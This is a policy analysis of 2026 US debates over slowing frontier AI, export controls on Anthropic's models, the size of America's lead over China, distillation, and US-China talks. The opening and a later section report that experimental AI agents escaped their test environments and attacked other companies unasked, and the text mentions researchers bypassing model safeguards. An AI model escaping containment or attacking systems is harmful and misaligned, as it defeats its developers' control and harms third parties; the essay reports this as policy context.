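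On September 11 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) reported that experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acted without human direction, escaping their test environments and attacking at least ten other companies between April and August. Amodei called for a slowdown the next day. On September 15 Michael Faulkender, who chairs AFPI's work on AI, issued a statement favoring using existing authorities to deal with legitimate national security risks while protecting America's lead.

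### Brands and reciprocal restraint

Hal Brands went further toward accepting a slowdown, even though he had criticized Trump in 2025 for weakening policies that might hold Beijing back. In a column that AEI published four days after Amodei's call, he argued that the United States could slow down and stay ahead of China. His condition was that any government considering a pause or pacing must "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint".

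Thiessen's objection to a slowdown assumes that China would keep going while America waited. Brands treats China's behavior as something American policy can change. His position is compatible with a hawkish view of Beijing because it does not require trusting the Chinese government to stop on its own. But it also makes the slowdown conditional on changing China's behavior, which may be hard.

China could agree to restrain its AI development, or the United States could force it to, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. The law professor Peter Salib combines the two approaches in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If he is right, describing a slowdown as a way of "staying ahead" will help persuade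 American hawks but not Beijing.

### Controls in the name of security

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration twice intervened in the release of frontier models on security grounds. It almost abandoned the first intervention because of China. On May 21, Trump canceled a signing ceremony after reading a draft executive order on AI. He told reporters that the country was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

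He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), AI companies had objected to a 90-day review of new models, and the final version shortened it to 30 days. The same analysis attributes the administration's new interest in oversight to Mythos and the approaching midterm elections. Polls showed that voters disliked AI, and Bannon's wing of Trump's movement was urging him to vet new models.

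Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. Trump included a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

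The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Mahmood welcomed the order the same day in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026). He approved of letting national security agencies test the most powerful models "in a voluntary and timely manner" and said officials now had to build the expertise to do it. That may be difficult, since CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time staff and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200, according to the German Marshall Fund.

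Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models, including foreign Anthropic employees working in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

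The letter stretched export law in two ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or trained parameters. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the whole directive on June 30.

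The administration had just renounced licensing, but it could still require a license because it presented the measure as a way to keep dangerous technology from foreigners. Security hawks have long supported such measures. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes hawks on the Soviet Union, and now on China, as wanting strict control of American technology so that nobody else gets it. An export order also needs no new agency or vote in Congress. This order stopped Americans from using the models too, although its stated target was foreign access.

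The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) has supported government power over an AI company in another security dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and a federal court set the designation aside in August. AFPI disagreed with the ruling, saying the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

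### Objections from free-market conservatives and from safety advocates

Free-market groups suspected that the administration was regulating AI under another name. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance was glad that Trump had rejected a system like the one for approving new drugs. But in the group's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), he asked how "voluntary" the process would be and said Congress should set the rules. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction, but that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He thought officials could use that discretion against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic.

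The letter to Anthropic gave these critics a stronger case. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called it "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". But Lutnick acted after Anthropic had released Fable, so this was closer to a recall. Still, other companies could see what might happen if they did not cooperate. On the day of the first exemptions, according to Mayer Brown, another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

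Anthropic objected to the process more than to the principle. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had shown the company only a narrow way around the safeguards, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) similarly argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may have only private, one-off orders, which leave the public unable to judge the threat.

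Such orders may also help China. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after Anthropic's shutdown, promoting it as something any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Z.ai cannot have built the model in a day, but it used the order to promote it. The release is little evidence of how many customers switched. The risk is still awkward for hawks, because foreign customers who fear losing access to American AI have a reason to choose a Chinese model they can keep.

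People worried about loss of control, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, have the opposite complaint. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) concludes that the June order addresses cybersecurity and national security but not broader AI safety. The order gives no role to CAISI, the office that AFPI wants to strengthen. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that frontier laboratories have good reasons to raise the alarm but also a commercial interest in advertising how powerful their models are. He thought this made it more important for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself.

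The attacks described in AFPI's September report show how little existing authorities cover. The review in Trump's order covers models that a company is preparing to release, but these agents were experimental. Export controls restrict who may use a model, which would not have stopped an American laboratory from losing control of its own. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But computer-crime law mainly targets people who break in intentionally, and nobody had asked the agents in the Hugging Face incident to attack the targets they chose.

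Testing models for hacking ability helps somewhat, because an agent may need that ability to escape. Officials would also need to learn how a model behaves when nobody has told it to attack anything, but Trump's order does not instruct them to find out.

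## What the disagreement turns on

The further ahead of China the United States is, the longer it can test its models or slow their development without falling behind. Hawks on both sides of the argument tend to assume they know the size of that lead. They also make assumptions about how Chinese companies keep up, what slows them most, and whether Beijing would accept limits of its own.

### How large is the American lead?

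In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of AFPI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's frontier AI was about seven months behind America's. His testimony, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), takes the number from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score for each model. Seven months is the average gap since 2023, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months over that period. CAISI tested one Chinese model that April, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind.

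In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. A week later, a report by British and American government testers, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that it was well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts at exploiting browser flaws, it never gained full control of a target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries.

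The late-2026 measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries, though it leaves out any closed Chinese models. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

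Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3 the open-weight leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had already started selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, when the gap was only 52 days. Hawks can therefore cite 52 days or 93 days for the same model, depending on how close they want the race to look.

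The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten in its previous tests.

By the end of 2026, the American lead was about three months in general ability and about six in hacking. Mahmood's estimate of seven months is now too high for general ability but close for hacking, which matters more to someone worried about attacks on the power grid. All these tests cover models that people outside the company can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be larger. Measuring it would require testing unreleased models in both countries. American officials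 can ask their own companies for access but have no way to get it in China.

### Does China advance by itself or by following?

Much of the hawks' evidence of copying concerns distillation, in which a Chinese company trains its own model on an American model's answers to a huge number of questions. The company collects the answers through accounts opened under false names or through resellers that hide where requests come from. According to Mahmood, Anthropic has reported finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that produced more than 16 million exchanges, and one company, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges.

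In September 2026 three American security agencies accused MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Decoder thought K3's weak hacking results supported a similar accusation by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A copied model might well pick up only the skills its makers asked about, but a company that cared more about coding than hacking would produce the same pattern.

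Outright theft is a separate problem. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about Google's AI systems. Mahmood worries even more about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could immediately run an exact copy of the model. His evidence that foreign governments already steal weights is a report of what unnamed insiders believe, which is much weaker than a conviction.

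Mahmood also cites the lag itself as evidence of copying. He says copying would naturally keep China a few months behind year after year, while independent research would be unlikely to. Epoch's data only partly support this, because the gap varies between four and 14 months. Two countries that read the same research papers and improve at similar rates could also stay a few months apart. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds China up.

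Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, testified at the same hearing. Chan (2026) called the distillation campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain Chinese progress, since distillation can improve a model only so far. He pointed to published Chinese work on making models cheaper to run, which American researchers recognize as original.

In autumn 2026, American companies tightened their defenses against distillation, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese models depend on it. For about two months no Chinese company released a flagship model, and many people took this as proof that the copying had been essential. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese columnist She Zongming called it the plainest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, and cited Moonshot's own explanation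 for K3, which credits new designs for the model and its training. The release is good evidence against complete dependence, but Moonshot could still have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it collected before the defenses went up. A longer run of Chinese releases under tight defenses would be better evidence.

### What a pause would cost: an illustration

The amount of copying matters because a company that copies slows down when there is nothing new to copy. Suppose the United States leads by L months and pauses alone for T months. If f is the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying new American work, China advances by (1 − f)T months during the pause, so the remaining lead is L − (1 − f)T months.

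The table shows the result of a six-month pause. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured f.

| American lead before the pause | No Chinese progress depends on copying (f = 0) | Half of it does (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |

If America's lead is seven months, as Mahmood has it, America would still be ahead after a six-month pause, whether or not half of China's progress comes from copying. If the lead is three months, Raschka's figure, the pause would use up all of it even if half of China's progress comes from copying.

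The formula is crude. It assumes that copying stops the day the pause begins, but a company seven months behind could still learn from the many American models already released, so the right-hand column is too optimistic for the United States. The formula also treats every month of progress as equal, which Thiessen would reject because he thinks a lost lead in self-improving AI may be impossible to recover.

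Hawks who stress Chinese theft weaken their own case against a pause. The more China depends on copying, the less America would lose by pausing and the less it would gain by hurrying, since its discoveries soon reach China anyway. The case against a pause is strongest if China can innovate without American help.

A real delay can also set back progress by much less than its length suggests. Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks. If the whole country had stopped AI development for that long, a three-month lead would have shrunk to about a month and a half, assuming no copying. But the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and its American competitors did not stop. The estimate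 does not measure the lead over China, but it suggests that T in the formula should be the progress lost, which may be far less than the length of the delay.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. This could protect the lead, though the company would lose sales, because research would continue while distillers had fewer model outputs to train on.

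### Do rules or chips matter more?

Security hawks rank export controls above deregulation because computing power is where China is furthest behind. Chinese companies can't copy computing power the way they can copy an American model's answers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

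Rules and chip shortages also slow companies in different ways. If the government held every new American model for a 30-day review, each would come out a month late, but the delay would not grow from one model to the next as long as the company kept working in the meantime. A chip shortage slows every experiment a company runs, so the effect can build up over years. The transparency and safety duties in state laws are more like the review, while a law that stopped training or made it much more expensive would be more like a chip shortage.

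This is why security hawks such as Brands objected so strongly when Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China. In their view, the administration was selling China what it lacked most while removing rules that might slow American laboratories a little. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips also reached China illegally through Malaysia.

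Supporters of sales reply that controls push China to make its own chips. Chan provides some evidence for this, though he considers export controls a critical tool and wants to keep them on the most advanced chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later, because laboratories that once relied on Nvidia now help Huawei and others improve their products.

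Market share can be misleading because controls that keep American chips out of China raise the Chinese share even when Chinese factories produce few chips and laboratories have less computing power than they want. Chan says Chinese chips are still well behind Nvidia's, and that Chinese factories struggle to make advanced ones in volume because they cannot buy the best Dutch lithography machines. The case for controls will weaken considerably if Chinese manufacturers meet their goal of raising output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

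The disagreement depends largely on when hawks expect AI to become decisive. A hawk who expects AGI within a few years should prefer export controls, since a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would arrive too late to matter. One who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry that controls will create a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

Controls also do less for a hawk who defines winning as market share. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Free Chinese models are already popular abroad and in Silicon Valley. Pottinger and Tobin, who served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, complain in *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) that Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash now run them. They argue that the models undermine the roughly $700 billion that American companies will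 invest in AI infrastructure this year. Stopping that would depend more on better defenses against copying, or on cheaper American models, than on faster ones.

### Would Beijing reciprocate?

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These measures would go beyond China's existing reviews of AI services. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

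The essay weakens the claim that nobody in China worries about losing control of AI. But a party journal can publish a fear without committing the government to act on it, and rules for Chinese companies are easier for Xi to accept than limits agreed with a rival. Chan's account of Chinese priorities suggests one limit that Beijing might sign. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, it would give up little by agreeing to limit superintelligence, and less than by agreeing to limit AI in general.

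Trump and Xi have begun to talk about this. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

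Neither government has offered to slow down. The talks show that Beijing will discuss dangers both countries face, which is more than Herman expected when he called mutual limits illusory. But the talks do not yet meet Brands's condition of reciprocal restraint.

Verification may be the hardest part. Arms inspectors could count missiles, and they could probably find large data centers by their size and electricity use. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data center is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A cap on computing power would be easier to check than a cap on what models can do, but it would become less useful as Chinese engineers, who have specialized in efficiency, got more out of each chip. Software can also move between sites, and no inspector can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

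Export controls make a verified slowdown both easier and harder. They give Washington something to trade, which Salib thinks a deal would need. Location features on American chips, an idea in the AI Action Plan, could help inspectors track them. But the more China relies on smuggled and Huawei chips, the fewer of its chips Washington can track. Hawks who want to keep the option of a verified slowdown have a reason to seek talks before Chinese chipmaking catches up.

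Both sides would learn more from a small agreement than from further argument about Chinese intentions. They could start by using the incident channel after a real accident, then let outside inspectors check a few declared data centers. If Beijing refused even that while Washington offered the same access, Thiessen's pessimism would look justified.

### Whom the race story serves

Critics on the left and among AI researchers object instead that the race story helps companies that lobby for contracts and against regulation. Chan's testimony supports part of this criticism, because if Chinese officials are not rushing to build AGI, the laboratories trying to build it may mostly be competing with each other.

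The industry's interests differ, however. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants strict controls. Pottinger and Tobin openly base their case against Chinese models on protecting American investment. Free-market conservatives make a similar criticism when they accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

The hawks answer that the threat is real regardless of who profits from saying so. China conducts surveillance in Xinjiang and its military is working on drone swarms, whatever American lobbyists want. A jury convicted Ding, and Chan, who is not enthusiastic about the race, also wants to stop the distillation campaigns.

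Both points can be true. A company's interest gives little reason to doubt court-tested evidence of Chinese espionage, but more reason to check figures that only the company can see, such as Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts. The criticism is strongest when a company argues that it should not be regulated because China is dangerous. That argument needs evidence that a particular rule would slow American AI enough to matter, and the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate that effect.
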